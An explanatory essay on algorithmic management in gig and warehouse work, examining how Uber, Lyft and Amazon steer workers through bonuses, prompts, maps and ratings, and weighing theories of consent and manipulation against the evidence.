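# Algorithmic management and engineered engagement in gig and warehouse work, and what they show about AI that directs people

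## What algorithmic management is and why platforms steer workers instead of ordering them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do what managers did: assign work, set pay, and monitor, evaluate, discipline and dismiss workers. It developed on ride-hail platforms such as Uber and Lyft, which match passengers with drivers who use their own cars, and it has gone furthest there, in food delivery and in large warehouses. The company that runs the platform or warehouse (the operator) chooses the software's goals. Some of the software gives plain instructions, but much of it persuades workers with bonuses almost within reach, badges, ratings, and messages that arrive just as a driver is about to stop. A worker who responds may work longer or faster than she had planned and regard it as her own decision, while the operator gets the labour it wanted. Researchers have about ten years of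 evidence on how often this happens, how strong the effect is and who gains. The evidence also bears on AI agents that hire, schedule and instruct people, since they could use all of these methods and tailor them to each worker.

Wood's *Algorithmic Management* (2021), a review of the field for the European Commission, traces the term to a 2015 study of Uber and Lyft drivers by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin later sorted the tasks of algorithmic management into three functions, direction, evaluation and discipline. They also identified six techniques, which a newer review, also titled *Algorithmic Management*, lists as recommending, restricting, recording, rating, replacing and rewarding. A steering feature is any part of the software meant to change how long, where, how fast or on what terms a person works without ordering them to change. Most steering features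 recommend or reward, which leaves the worker a choice.

An ordinary driving shift includes all of the managerial tasks. In the studies Wood reviews, the driver switches on the app, receives a trip request and has about 15 seconds to accept it. The platform caps the fare according to distance, city and the supply of drivers. The phone records how sharply the driver brakes and accelerates. Passengers rate the driver from one to five stars, and the app averages the last 500 ratings. In Britain, Uber logged drivers out for ten minutes if they did not accept a job. In the United States, a driver whose average fell below roughly 4.6 stars faced deactivation, which ends access to the work by suspending or closing the account.

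In an Amazon warehouse, workers get their instructions from a handheld scanner. Amazon shelves its goods in no fixed order, so workers depend on the software to find anything, and the scanner shows them the next item, its shelf and the route. Every scan is recorded, so managers can see when someone took a break or went to the toilet. The system calculates how many items each worker handles per hour, compares this rate with a target based on earlier rates, and ranks the workforce. At one British site, human managers told the slowest tenth to speed up. At one or more American sites, the software automatically generated dismissals for low productivity, although managers could intervene. The software has less control over pay, because the employer normally fixes an hourly wage in advance, but productivity can affect access to paid hours. Workers at one warehouse in Britain received a text message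 on the morning of a shift that confirmed or cancelled it according to the previous day's productivity. Most of this fieldwork dates from the 2010s, and details such as the 4.6 threshold describe the systems of that time.

### How much the software decides alone

Wood adapted a scale for self-driving cars to algorithmic management. At the conditional level, the software directs, evaluates and disciplines workers, but at certain moments it needs a human manager to respond before it can function properly. At the high level, it runs without such help, though a manager can still review and reverse its decisions. At the full level, no manager could intervene. Wood placed Amazon's warehouses near the conditional level, and Uber and the food delivery companies Deliveroo and Foodora near the high level. He found no example of the full level and thought it might never be practical without artificial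 general intelligence.

The scale measures who can overrule the software, not how capable the software is. An AI manager far more capable than anything Wood saw in 2021 would still be at the high level as long as its owner could undo a dismissal.

Outsiders have trouble telling where a real system falls on the scale. Researchers had widely described Uber's deactivations as automatic, but the company maintained that a person had reviewed those of its British drivers. When Wood wrote, Uber had not disclosed how the reviews worked. Workers can also mistake software's decisions for human ones. Kumar and Narayanan (2026) interviewed 16 Indian gig workers for *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* and report that they believed humans were making decisions about orders, pay and incentives that the platforms had left to software. The sample is too small to represent the millions of people in Indian gig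 work, but it shows that workers' accounts can be wrong about what a system does.

### Why ride-hail operators avoid giving orders

Ride-hail passengers expect a car within minutes, at almost any hour and in almost any district, so the operator needs drivers spread across the city. Assigning them shifts, as a bus company does, would weaken the operator's legal claim that they are independent contractors.

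In its annual report for 2025, Uber argues that drivers are contractors because, among other things, they can choose "whether, when, and where" to provide services, may drive for competitors and supply the vehicle. If courts or legislators made drivers employees, Uber would owe them minimum wages, overtime, breaks and benefits, and it expects it would have to raise fares significantly and fundamentally change its business model. Ordering a driver to be at the airport at six o'clock would be evidence that the driver is an employee. French judges have already treated a food courier's subordination to a platform as a sign of employment.

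So the operator strongly needs labour at particular times and places but has good reason not to command it. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for living and working conditions, explains in *Platform work* (2025) that platforms often rely on incentives and soft nudges because they cannot impose fixed hours or formal productivity targets on contractors. Relying on money alone would be expensive, and a badge or a well-timed message costs much less than a bonus. Uber expects driver shortages in most of its markets and warns investors that it may have to raise incentives where they occur.

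Employment law gives platforms a reason to steer workers instead of ordering them, but that doesn't explain every use of steering or prove that Uber designed any particular feature to get around the law. Workers who can come and go as they please need some inducement whatever the law says. Many drivers also value that freedom, and Uber predicts that some would quit if it made them employees.

Drivers' freedom is also narrower than the word "contractor" suggests. James Bloodworth, whose account Wood cites, signed up with Uber in Britain and had to accept 80 percent of the jobs the app gave him. The company told him at his induction that he could not pick and choose. American drivers could not see the fare or destination before accepting a job. Once a driver is online, the company comes close to giving orders. Steering matters most for whether to log on, where to wait and when to stop, which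 formally remain the driver's decisions.

### Who pays for idle time

The operator and the driver both want more trips because both earn money from each one, but their interests differ over the time between trips. Suppose passengers in a city take 200 trips in an hour. Each trip lasts 18 minutes and earns the driver $12 and the operator $4. (These figures are invented and leave out the drive to the pickup.) The operator can serve these trips with 100 drivers or with 130.

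| | 100 drivers | 130 drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Trips in the hour | 200 | 200 |
| Trips per driver | 2.0 | 1.54 |
| Earnings per driver | $24.00 | $18.46 |
| Free cars at any moment | 40 | 70 |
| Operator's income | $800 | $800 |

The thirty extra drivers reduce every other driver's hourly earnings by 23 percent. The operator pays nothing extra for them, because it pays drivers only for trips, and it now has 70 free cars instead of 40. If free cars are scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest one is inversely proportional to the square root of their number, so passengers wait about a quarter less.

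Shorter waits should attract more passengers, which helps both the operator and the drivers, but not equally. With 130 drivers on the road, the operator takes in more than before once trips exceed 200, while the original hundred drivers earn less than their previous $24 an hour until trips reach 260. The thirty new drivers may still welcome $18.46 an hour if they had no better use for the time.

Leaving the trade was costly for drivers in New York, which made it harder for low pay to correct itself through drivers quitting. About 80 percent had acquired a vehicle to enter the trade and stood to lose that investment if they switched to other work, according to The New School's *New report supports minimum pay for app-based drivers in New York City*. Equitable Growth's *New evidence on the success of gig-worker pay standards for ride-hail drivers* reports that drivers there spent around 40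 percent of their working time waiting for a request or driving to a pickup, without pay.

In *An Earnings Standard for New York City's App-based Drivers*, a study for the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission, the economists Parrott and Reich (2018) thought the conflict was built into the business. They wrote, in a passage quoted by the NZ Herald, that "the app business model works only if it keeps driver utilization low". Utilization is the share of working time a driver spends with a passenger in the car.

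"Only" turned out to be too strong. In early 2019 New York introduced a minimum payment per trip, with a reward for companies that kept their drivers busier. *New York City's Gig Driver Pay Standard* (2020), from the Center for New York City Affairs, reports that average gross pay rose from $28.27 an hour in June 2018 to $30.75 a year later. Utilization also rose, yet passengers' waits fell by a minute, or nearly 18 percent. This before-and-after comparison, made by the institute where Parrott worked on the original proposal, cannot establish that the rule caused the shorter waits, but it does show that busier drivers and quicker pickups can go together. An operator that pays nothing for idle time has little reason to look for ways to achieve both.

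A warehouse employer pays by the hour, so it bears the cost of idle time. It can set shifts and discipline workers who miss them, so it doesn't need to coax anyone into turning up. Instead, it puts pressure on workers' pace, which it can also set by order. Wood describes pickers in an Italian Amazon warehouse who often had to run to keep up with the scanner, which displayed the next item while they were still loading the last. A gig driver who ignores a game on her phone may lose a bonus, but a picker has to meet her target even if the warehouse adds points or contests and she ignores them.

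### Games, nudges and ordinary incentive pay

Eurofound defines gamification as adding game elements, such as points, badges and leaderboards, to settings that are not games. Employers used it before apps existed, for example in "employee of the month" awards. Software has made it faster and more personal, because platforms break jobs into small tasks, record each one and can immediately display a new score or challenge. A nudge shifts behaviour by changing how a choice is presented, without forbidding options or changing the pay much.

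Ordinary incentive pay, by contrast, changes what an option is worth, and a worker who responds to it may simply be taking a better offer. Examples include higher fares on a rainy evening and piece rates.

In practice, operators combine incentive pay, gamification and nudges. A driver's app might offer her $30 for completing 20 trips by Sunday, which drivers call a quest. The $30 is incentive pay. The progress bar and the medal at the end are gamification. If she tries to log off after 17 trips and the app shows her how close she is, with a larger button for carrying on than for stopping, that is a nudge. To separate the effect of the display from that of the money, one can ask whether she would have driven the last three trips for the same money with a plain screen. If so, the display didn't change what she did. Observers can rarely make that comparison, and without it, long hours during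 a bonus week are poor evidence of manipulation.

Some game elements affect what workers earn. Wood reports that Deliveroo sorted its riders in Germany into three ranked groups, which it called badges. Riders with the top badge could book upcoming shifts from 11 a.m. on Monday, the second group from 1 p.m. and the last from 5 p.m., when the good shifts might be gone. A rider who worked to keep a high badge was therefore protecting her income, whether or not she enjoyed the game.

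### How far the software has spread

Algorithmic management now reaches well beyond platforms, though estimates of its extent differ greatly. The OECD asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating staff. Ninety percent of American managers said their firm had at least one, against an average of 79 percent in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 40 percent in Japan. The OECD attributes the high figures to its broad definition, which includes programs that only log working time. Surveys of workers give lower figures. *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that software allocates the schedules of 24 percent of EU workers and the tasks of 21 percent, while only 2 percent work under all its main types of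 monitoring and algorithmic management at once. The survey covered 70,316 people, according to Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace*. Eurofound's *A new world of work* puts the share whose working time a computer program determines at 10 percent, less than half the Joint Research Centre's figure for schedules. Schedules and task lists, the most common forms of algorithmic management in the Joint Research Centre's data, are orders. Using the same data, Mariscal de Gante Martin and Villani (2026) found the strongest links to lost discretion and more intense work where software dictates how people carry out their tasks and how fast.

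## Theory: how work can feel chosen while it serves someone else's goal

In the 1970s the sociologist Michael Burawoy worked as a machine operator in a South Chicago factory, after telling managers and workers that he was there to study them. Industrial sociologists had usually asked why workers held back, but Burawoy found people working very hard for little reward. In Social Science Bites' *Michael Burawoy on Sociology and the Workplace* (2016), he recalled that the workers were furious when he asked them why, because they did not believe they were working hard. His *Manufacturing Consent* (1979) explains why they worked so hard, and other researchers have since applied that explanation to ride-hail drivers and warehouse workers.

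### The game of making out

The factory paid by the piece. Each job had a quota that counted as 100 percent, and operators earned incentive pay for anything above it and a guaranteed minimum wage if they fell below it. With a hypothetical quota of 20 pieces an hour, an operator who made 12 would earn the same as one who made 19, while one who made 25 would earn a bonus on the last five. Operators called reaching their personal target "making out". Some were content with 125 percent, and others were in a foul mood unless they reached 140, which everyone treated as the ceiling.

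Burawoy argues that this contest led workers to accept the whole system. A shift at a machine is long and dull, and a target made it something they could win. The hours passed faster, and an operator who made out on a difficult job gained standing among the others. But to play, he had to accept the quota, the piece rates and the foreman's supervision as the rules of the game. Operators did object to particular quotas, and slowed down on jobs where they thought the quota was hopeless, but these objections didn't challenge the system itself. Winning meant producing more, which was what management wanted, and foremen often helped. Much of the conflict was among the workers, who competed for the easier jobs and put pressure on anyone who exceeded the ceiling.

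Burawoy called the result consent, meaning that workers actively cooperate with the employer's aims in a way that neither force nor pay alone explains. The operators consented by playing the game, and they did not have to admire the company or agree with it to do so.

Force does not explain the Chicago workers' effort well, because the company could not easily fire people. Wages explain only part of it, because the guaranteed minimum did not depend on output. Burawoy wrote in the book that in these conditions "coercion must be supplemented by the organization of consent" (quoted in Minotakis, 2026, *Thinking with and beyond Michael Burawoy*). He also argued that playing the game, more than the bonus, gave managers and workers a common interest.

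Burawoy also had a larger, Marxist purpose. Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* had described how employers take the planning of work away from workers and leave them only the execution. In *Between Marxist Orthodoxy and Critical Theory*, a talk on that book, Burawoy replied that such control requires at least minimal consent, and that workers' own ways of coping with dull work help explain why they give it. He argued that a feudal peasant could see what the lord took because he handed it over as rent, whereas a wage worker can't see when she has covered her wage and begun to produce the employer's profit. The employer therefore has to secure this surplus while keeping it hidden, and a game about quotas does both. Readers who reject Marx's theory of profit can still accept the argument about games, which requires only that the employer gains from the extra effort and that the game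 draws attention away from its terms.

The claim that play mattered more than money is harder to establish. The operators did earn a bonus, and Burawoy could not remove it to see whether they kept playing. He later worked in a Hungarian machine shop with similar machines and piece rates but no guaranteed minimum, and found that people there worked harder. Insecurity can evidently produce at least as much effort as consent. Both findings come from one observer in two factories. Burawoy acknowledged that his Marxism affected what he looked for, though he had not expected such hard work in Chicago.

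### Consent or necessity

A ride-hail driver usually has neither of the protections that made the Chicago factory workers' effort puzzling. She earns nothing between trips, and she can lose her account over low ratings. *The Taking Economy* (Calo and Rosenblat, 2017) reports that drivers could also lose their accounts for refusing or cancelling too many requests. Its evidence comes mainly from driver forums, along with interviews and Rosenblat's contact with more than 400 drivers between 2014 and 2017. In August 2016 Uber softened its rule on refusals, so that drivers who refused too many requests might face only a temporary time-out. *Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* (Rosenblat and Stark, 2016), based on nine months of research, concludes that Uber had significant indirect control over how drivers worked, and that this control depended on the company knowing more than they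 did.

Minotakis adds constant surveillance, faster work and a higher risk of accidents, all under the threat of unemployment. On this view, a driver works twelve hours because she has a car payment to meet, and explaining her effort doesn't require a theory of games. Describing that effort as consent makes her sound like a partner in the arrangement and shifts attention from the terms of the work to her state of mind. Burawoy later conceded that he had not foreseen the political offensive against American unions in the 1980s, which removed much of the security his theory assumed.

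But need and play may explain different parts of the same shift. Need can explain why a courier logs on and stays out for ten hours. Play may explain why he also tries to work out which restaurant to wait beside, or how many offers to refuse to get better ones. Minotakis, drawing on Cant's *Riding for Deliveroo*, treats such attempts to beat the algorithm as a later form of making out, since couriers compete with one another to master a system they did not choose. He concludes that consent and coercion form a "precarious continuum".

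That is plausible, but a courier short of money has good reason to look for the best restaurant, so his ingenuity does not prove consent. It would be better evidence if he kept playing when it didn't affect his pay, or kept working as hard once his income was secure.

The courier's game also differs from the machinists' in ways that make his consent less stable. The machinists knew their quotas, while the courier guesses at rules that the company can change overnight. Minotakis notes that sudden pay changes add to workers' frustration, particularly during disputes. The machinists had also largely made their own game out of a payment system, whereas an app's designers can write the game, record every move and adjust it to get the behaviour they want.

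### What separates manipulation from persuasion

Burawoy's theory does not settle whether anyone wrongs the worker. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) offers an account that bears on this question and applies it to Uber. In its example, a car dealer wants her sales staff to stay later in summer. She persuades them if she argues that customers shop later on long evenings and that the staff would earn more commission, or if she offers overtime pay, because she acts openly and they can decide that the extra hours are not worth it. She coerces them if she threatens their jobs and they have no acceptable alternative, but they still know what is happening and why they gave in. She manipulates them if she makes the threat without having the authority to fire anyone, because she has misled them about their options.

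Susser and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, hidden influence on another person's decisions. It typically exploits a weakness in how people decide, such as a preoccupation with arbitrary goals, and it is more worrying the more closely the manipulator tailors it to one person, but concealment is the only necessary condition. Strictly, a failed attempt is not manipulation, and outsiders can seldom tell how a message affected someone's thinking. Susser and colleagues therefore judge manipulative practices, meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to manipulate people.

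The definition has some unexpected implications. Friends who parade martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink are not manipulating him, because he can see what they are doing. But if they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol, knowing that he will read them, that is manipulation, even if the articles are true and he agrees that he should stay sober. A worker can therefore be manipulated into a decision that is good for her.

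Other philosophers define manipulation differently. Anne Barnhill counts even a blatant guilt trip as manipulation. Cass Sunstein asks whether an influence sufficiently engages a person's capacity to reflect, and he doubts anyone can say how much must be disclosed before an influence stops being hidden. Must a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes also explain the psychology of disgust? Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on reasonable assumptions about why things are as they are, so a smoker can roughly guess why the picture is there. The warning would be manipulative if the alcohol lobby had secretly paid officials to require it, hoping to turn smokers into drinkers.

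Calo and Rosenblat put more weight on exploitation than on concealment. In what they call digital market manipulation, a firm discovers and exploits the limits of people's ability to pursue their own interests. A price of $9.99, for example, exploits a limit common among shoppers. A platform designs the whole setting in which a driver makes decisions, can keep changing that setting, and records what she does in it, so it may find weaknesses particular to her. She also depends on the platform for income. By this definition, an influence can be manipulative even if the driver sees it plainly, just as shoppers can see the price.

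Good design also influences people, but it improves their understanding of their own situation. Calo and Rosenblat give the example of cancellation fees. In most cities Uber paid drivers a fee if a passenger kept them waiting for five minutes, but its app had no timer. One driver who asked for time stamps was told that the wait had lasted four minutes and 59 seconds. Lyft's app displayed a timer, so its drivers could see when they had earned the fee. Calo and Rosenblat could not tell whether Uber's design was meant to withhold pay or resulted from a technical problem. Uber denied intending to harm drivers, and in 2017 it was adding a timer city by city.

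### A bonus, a prompt and a map

In March 2017 Uber offered a driver in Cincinnati $50 on top of fares for completing 16 trips between noon and 10 p.m. and accepting at least 85 percent of requests. The bonus is worth about $3 a trip to a driver who completes all 16, and a driver who completes 15 gets none of it. That cutoff may keep a tired driver on the road, but she can see it before she starts. By the standard of Susser and colleagues, a quest with its terms stated in full is persuasion, like the car dealer's overtime pay.

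A bonus can be unfair even when its terms are clear. A driver who must accept requests without knowing the destination cannot estimate what the 85 percent condition will cost her. She may also be unable to check the company's count of the requests she accepted. Under an older Uber scheme that guaranteed an hourly rate, drivers who thought they had accepted every request later learned that the company's records showed otherwise. Some reported requests that appeared on the screen too briefly to accept. Slow phones and network delays could explain this, but if a company did it on purpose, the bonus would be manipulative even if the offer was clearly worded.

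Susser and colleagues accept that an incentive one person can resist may be irresistible to another with fewer alternatives. The $50 bonus may be closer to coercion than to persuasion for a driver who cannot pay the rent without it. But unlike a threat, the bonus leaves her no worse off than if the company had offered nothing, unless the company has lowered ordinary pay to fund it.

Scholars agree less about the prompt that appears when a driver tries to log off, sometimes with an earnings target the driver has nearly reached. Susser and colleagues judge that it exploits people's attachment to goals but is not manipulative, because it is neither hidden nor significantly targeted. They would call it manipulative if the app secretly matched the target to the driver's unpaid bills. Calo judges Uber's methods as a whole more harshly. Stanford CIS's *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push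 Its Drivers' Buttons* quotes him describing "manipulation that literally affects people's income".

The milder verdict seems too quick for a new driver, who can see the message but not how it works. If she reads that she is a few dollars short of some total, she may reasonably assume that the total matters, when it may simply be a number slightly above what she has earned. The influence is then partly hidden, according to Susser and colleagues' own test of reasonable assumptions. After a month of such messages she has probably worked out how they operate, and the prompt becomes open pressure that she can refuse. A false statement that demand is high would be deception however experienced she is.

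Uber's heat map is the clearest case of the three. The map colours districts by demand and marks surges, or temporary fare increases, in red. It also showed the exact surge premium until October 2015, when Uber removed the figures and kept the colours. A driver who crosses the city towards a red district bears the cost of the journey and may find ordinary fares when she arrives. Calo and Rosenblat compare the map to a bait and switch. Susser and colleagues call it clearly manipulative because, they argue, it mixes current demand with predicted demand and Uber intentionally misled drivers.

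Calo and Rosenblat inferred the intention, since they had no access to the company's internal decisions. Even an accurate map can disappoint drivers, because when they all head for the same district, they end the shortage that raised the price. But Uber had the exact figures and used to display them. Without them, a driver can't tell whether the trip is worth making, while the company still gets another car where it wants one. Experienced drivers advise one another not to chase the surge, so the map presumably misleads newcomers most.

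### The case for steering

An app's designers influence workers whether they mean to or not, because some button has to be larger and some message has to come first. Many drivers would like direct orders even less than this influence. Making out relieved the boredom of Burawoy's machinists, and without it they would have had the same job and the day would have felt longer. A bonus is extra money, and even a rough map of demand may be more useful than driving around at random. Calo and Rosenblat acknowledge that platforms have created income for people who cannot or do not want to work a fixed shift. Drivers can also dismiss badges and prompts they dislike, an option machinists did not have with a foreman.

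This is a strong defence of bonuses with clear terms and of games that workers can take or leave. It is weaker on earnings, because a driver who stays out for a bonus may earn more that day but less per hour, and her extra hours can reduce what other drivers earn. Higher pay also does not fully answer the complaint about hidden steering. Susser and colleagues argue that it harms people by making them less the authors of their own decisions, which can happen even to someone who ends up richer. They accept that manipulation may sometimes be justified, but say the harm must still be weighed against the benefit.

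According to Burawoy's theory, enjoyment helps secure workers' cooperation, so a contented worker does not refute the theory. But if critics interpret contentment as manufactured consent and anger as a reaction to coercion, no finding could count against it.

The claim that workers can ignore steering is easier to check. Workers cannot knowingly ignore an influence they have not noticed, and a driver who refused requests could lose her bonus or, for a time, her account. Uber did let drivers turn off the feature that lined up the next request before the current trip ended. According to Susser and colleagues, the feature was on by default and came back on after breaks, so a driver who wanted time to think between trips had to keep turning it off.

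## How ride-hail apps steer drivers

In April 2017, Noam Scheiber described several of these features, including the one that lines up a driver's next request, in a New York Times investigation, *How Uber Uses Psychological Tricks to Push Its Drivers' Buttons*. Uber employed hundreds of social scientists and data scientists and experimented with video game techniques to influence its drivers, according to a summary by Shen (2017), *Uber Is Using Psychological Tricks to Influence Its Drivers*. Manne (2017) soon published a critical commentary, *How Uber uses innovative management tactics to incentivize its drivers*.

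Screenshots and company pages show what a driver sees and usually which decision the designer hoped to influence. They don't show whether a feature changes what drivers do, though calling features "tricks" or "tactics" implies that they do. Finding out whether a feature works, and on which drivers, requires comparing what drivers do with it and without it.

Scheiber wrote mostly about Uber, and both Uber and Lyft have since changed their apps. The table compares Uber's app in 2017 with what the two companies' guides for American drivers describe in 2026.

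| Feature | Uber in 2017 | Uber and Lyft in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings figure shown on logging off | Yes | Absent from both companies' guides to bonuses and rewards |
| Next trip offered during the current one | Yes | Uber |
| Map of busy areas and higher pay | Yes | Both |
| Bonus for a set number of trips | Yes | Both; Uber also uses earnings goals |
| Bonus for consecutive trips | Unclear | Driver blogs describe it; the main bonus guides do not |
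| Badges for good service | Yes | Lyft has a "favorite driver" feature |
| Status tiers | No | Both |
| Minimum passenger rating | Yes | Uber; Lyft also requires a good rating for rewards |

### The message at the end of a shift

Josh Streeter, who drove for Uber near Tallahassee, tried to log off shortly after seven in the morning on New Year's Day 2016. The app showed him a message saying he was $10 short of $330 in net earnings and asking whether he was sure he wanted to stop. The message had two buttons below it, one for going offline and one for driving on, and the second was already highlighted. Scheiber reported that drivers had seen such messages for months. Some used an apparently arbitrary sum, and others used what the driver had earned by the same point a week earlier.

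The driver got no bonus for reaching $330. She would earn the ordinary fare for one more trip, as she would have at $290 or $340, and nothing in the message helped her judge whether that trip was worth making. Uber was trying to influence her decision to stop. If she stayed out, Uber gained another car on the road, while she had to keep driving even if she was tired.

*Algorithmic Labor and Information Asymmetries* reproduces another version of the message, which read, "Demand is very high in your area. Make more money, don't stop now!" The claim about demand could be useful to a driver if it was true. Rosenblat and Stark found the message while studying about 1,350 items from five online driver forums between December 2014 and September 2015. They also interviewed seven drivers. They warn that people who post on forums may have stronger opinions or more problems than other drivers, so the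 collection shows that Uber sent these messages but not how most drivers reacted to them.

Uber's spokesman told Scheiber that the company showed drivers where demand was high and offered them incentives, but that any driver could stop by tapping a button. That was true, but it doesn't show how many did. A picture of Streeter's screen also can't show how many drivers pressed the highlighted button, or how many of those would have taken another trip anyway.

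Ride-hail companies can run experiments to find out how their messages affect drivers. Scheiber described one from 2013 in which consultants for Lyft showed a group of inexperienced drivers how much more they could earn by moving from a slow Tuesday morning to a busy Friday night. They showed another group the same difference as money lost by staying with Tuesday. The second version shifted more hours into busy periods, but Lyft decided not to use it. An outsider looking at the app afterwards could not have seen that the test had taken place or what Lyft had decided.

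### The next trip before this one ends

Uber's software can send a driver a new request while she still has a passenger in the car. Scheiber compared this to Netflix automatically starting the next episode. The feature removes the pause after a drop-off, when a driver is most likely to consider whether to keep working.

It also saves time. Uber's announcement of the feature, *Back to back rides*, explains that a car about to finish a trip nearby can often reach a passenger sooner than the closest free car. Suppose the closest free car is nine minutes away, while a busy one will drop off its passenger in two minutes and then need three more to reach the next. The new passenger waits five minutes instead of nine, and the busy driver spends only three unpaid minutes driving to the pickup, while the driver of the free car keeps waiting for a trip.

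Uber's *Information about back-to-back trips* promises drivers "more time earning and less time waiting". Of the features in the table, this one has the best claim to serve drivers as well as the company, because it reduces drivers' unpaid time. But Uber told Scheiber that the feature had at times produced so many trips in a row that drivers could not stop to use a toilet. After complaints, Uber added a pause button.

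For couriers, at least, the feature is still on by default. Uber's *Information about back-to-back deliveries* says that requests will appear automatically and that couriers can swipe up and tap a button to stop them. Letting a request expire can lower a driver's acceptance rate. The 15-second limit also meant that a driver with a passenger had to decide while driving. Uber (2025) announced that drivers would get more time to respond and see more detail about extra stops on the offer screen.

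### Maps and messages about demand

Drivers found Uber's surge map unreliable partly because the company set fares by the passenger's location rather than the driver's. Rosenblat and Stark explain that a driver could enter a zone where fares were 3.5 times the normal level and receive a request from a neighbouring area at 1.5 times. A trip with a normal fare of $10 would then bring in $15 instead of $35, before Uber's commission. Some passengers placed their pickup point just outside the zone and then phoned to redirect the driver.

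Rosenblat and Stark cite evidence from 2015 that surge pricing mainly moved drivers who were already working, although Uber maintained that it brought more drivers onto the road. If the evidence is right, passengers in the busy district benefited at the expense of those in the districts the drivers left, and the surge map lengthened drivers' hours less than its critics might suppose.

The company's treatment of drivers who responded too eagerly to surge pricing suggests that it put drivers' needs second. In September 2014, a support representative warned a driver that further complaints could lead to deactivation, after a passenger accused the driver of cancelling a trip to wait for a higher fare. The company treated crossing the city for a surge as helping the system work but waiting for one as manipulating it, though drivers did both for better pay.

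Uber also sent texts and emails that mixed current demand with forecasts. It told drivers in Dallas that "happy hour demand" was extremely high at that moment, and used much the same language to predict a busy weekend for drivers in New Orleans. One driver complained that a night advertised as the biggest of the year was dead. The support representative replied that Uber based its forecasts on previous years and that they would never be completely accurate. An honest forecast can still be wrong, and a driver who receives it as an alert cannot judge how much to rely on it. Scheiber reported that some male local managers at Uber also texted drivers under a woman's name, because they had found that more drivers responded. In Dallas, "Laura" would suggest that drivers head to a concert that was about to finish.

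Current maps give drivers more information. Uber's 2025 heat map uses red, orange and yellow for areas where drivers have recently had short waits, and purple for surge. It also shows the average wait, so drivers can now compare an area's colour with a number, although the number describes the recent past. Uber says the map is meant to help drivers decide where and when to go so that they stay busy.

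A driver who enters one of Lyft's Flash Turbo areas gets a bonus on her next ride, even if that ride takes her elsewhere. But she loses the bonus if she goes offline, cancels or misses the next request, according to Lyft's *Reach your earnings goals faster with Turbo*. The driver can be more certain of a reward for moving to the area, but she has less freedom to turn down the next trip.

### Quests and streaks

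A quest makes the last few trips worth far more than the first. Suppose Uber offers a driver $90 for completing 60 trips in a week, and no bonus for completing fewer. The bonus averages $1.50 a trip over all 60 trips. With 20 trips left, it works out to $4.50 for each remaining trip, and with three left, $30.

Near the end, the money alone gives her good reason to keep going. If the last three trips would take 90 minutes and earn her $24 after expenses, she would make $16 an hour without the bonus and $76 with it. Stopping would be a costly mistake unless she was too tired to drive safely. Most drivers would probably keep going at that point even if the app had no game-like features.

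The operator gains from the cutoff in another way, because it pays only the drivers who finish. Imagine that 100 drivers pursue this quest, 60 complete it, and the other 40 give up after an average of 45 trips. Together they complete 5,400 trips, and the operator pays $5,400 in bonuses. That comes to $1 a trip instead of the $1.50 that each driver had in mind. A flat bonus of $1 on every trip would have cost the same and left nobody with nothing, though it would also have given drivers less reason to continue late in the week. (Many of the trips would have happened without any bonus, so $1 understates what the operator pays for each extra one.)

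Real offers are similar in size. The Rideshare Guy's *Uber Quests Are Changing*, from a blog for drivers, puts the older quests at $1.50 to $2.25 a trip and warns readers not to finish one trip short of the target. Uber's current guide, *Driver Promotions*, gives the examples of $40 for 40 trips in a week and $100 for 30 trips in three days. Uber's *How and why do drivers earn extra?* says the company usually makes such offers to limit an expected imbalance between riders and drivers, such as at rush hour. That reason fits a bonus limited to a particular place and hour better than a weekly quest, which also rewards trips at quiet times.

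When Uber's quests counted trips, a five-minute trip counted as much as a trip to the airport, so a driver close to her target had reason to avoid long journeys. Uber then announced in *Quest Goals* (Giles, 2024) that quests would count earnings instead, which would "keep your earnings top of mind". The current promotions guide still describes trip targets, so drivers may meet either kind. When a driver chooses between earnings goals, a banner shows her qualifying earnings from the previous week. This helps her avoid a goal she is unlikely to reach, but it also gives her last week's total to beat. Some of the old log-off messages did much the same, except that a quest pays her for reaching the target and she has agreed to it in advance.

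Lyft's equivalent is the Ride Challenge, which lets drivers choose the exact number of rides to aim for. Lyft's *Tools to take your drive further* tells them, "The bigger your goal, the bigger your bonus per ride." The choice makes the challenge fairer to people with different amounts of time. However, a driver who commits to more rides for the better rate also forfeits more if she misses her goal, for example because her child falls ill on the last day. Lyft openly states the purpose in *The driver's guide to bonuses*, which says bonuses can help drivers decide "when, where, and how much to drive".

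Streak bonuses, which reward several trips in a row, discourage drivers from refusing trips more than from stopping for the night. According to Ridesharing Driver, another drivers' blog, a Lyft driver on a streak must accept every request, may not cancel one and may not go offline. Suppose a streak of three rides pays $15 and a driver has completed two. The third request is 20 minutes away and pays $6. She would normally refuse it, but now refusing would cost her the $15. Lyft introduced a 15-minute pause that lets drivers take a break without ending the streak. Not every driver gets these offers, and Gibbins and Perea, in *Lyft Ride Streak Bonuses and Uber Consecutive Trips Boost*, could not work out all the reasons why. These differences affect pay as well as hours, and finding the pattern requires records from many drivers.

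A bonus with enough conditions resembles a shift. Rosenblat and Stark describe hourly guarantees from about 2015, under which Uber promised selected drivers a minimum hourly income. Drivers typically had to sign up beforehand, stay online for at least 50 minutes of every hour, complete a trip each hour and accept 90 percent of requests. Some guarantees also required them to start trips in a particular area. Uber's current Boost+ promotion is looser, and drivers can sign up until an hour before a session starts. Participation is optional, but Uber sets the period and the zone in which trips must begin to earn the extra pay.

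### From badges to status tiers

In 2017, Uber passengers could give drivers badges such as Excellent Service, illustrated with a diamond, and Entertaining Drive, illustrated with Groucho Marx glasses. The badges came with no pay. They encouraged drivers to be pleasant, which passengers enjoyed, and they cost Uber almost nothing. Drivers who liked receiving them were no worse off unless they gave up time or money to earn them.

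Lyft has added a small practical benefit to the same kind of praise. A passenger can now mark a driver as a favourite, which gives that driver the first chance at the passenger's scheduled rides. A driver quoted on Lyft's website calls this "like another form of a tip", though Lyft is unlikely to publish a testimonial from a driver who finds the feature pointless.

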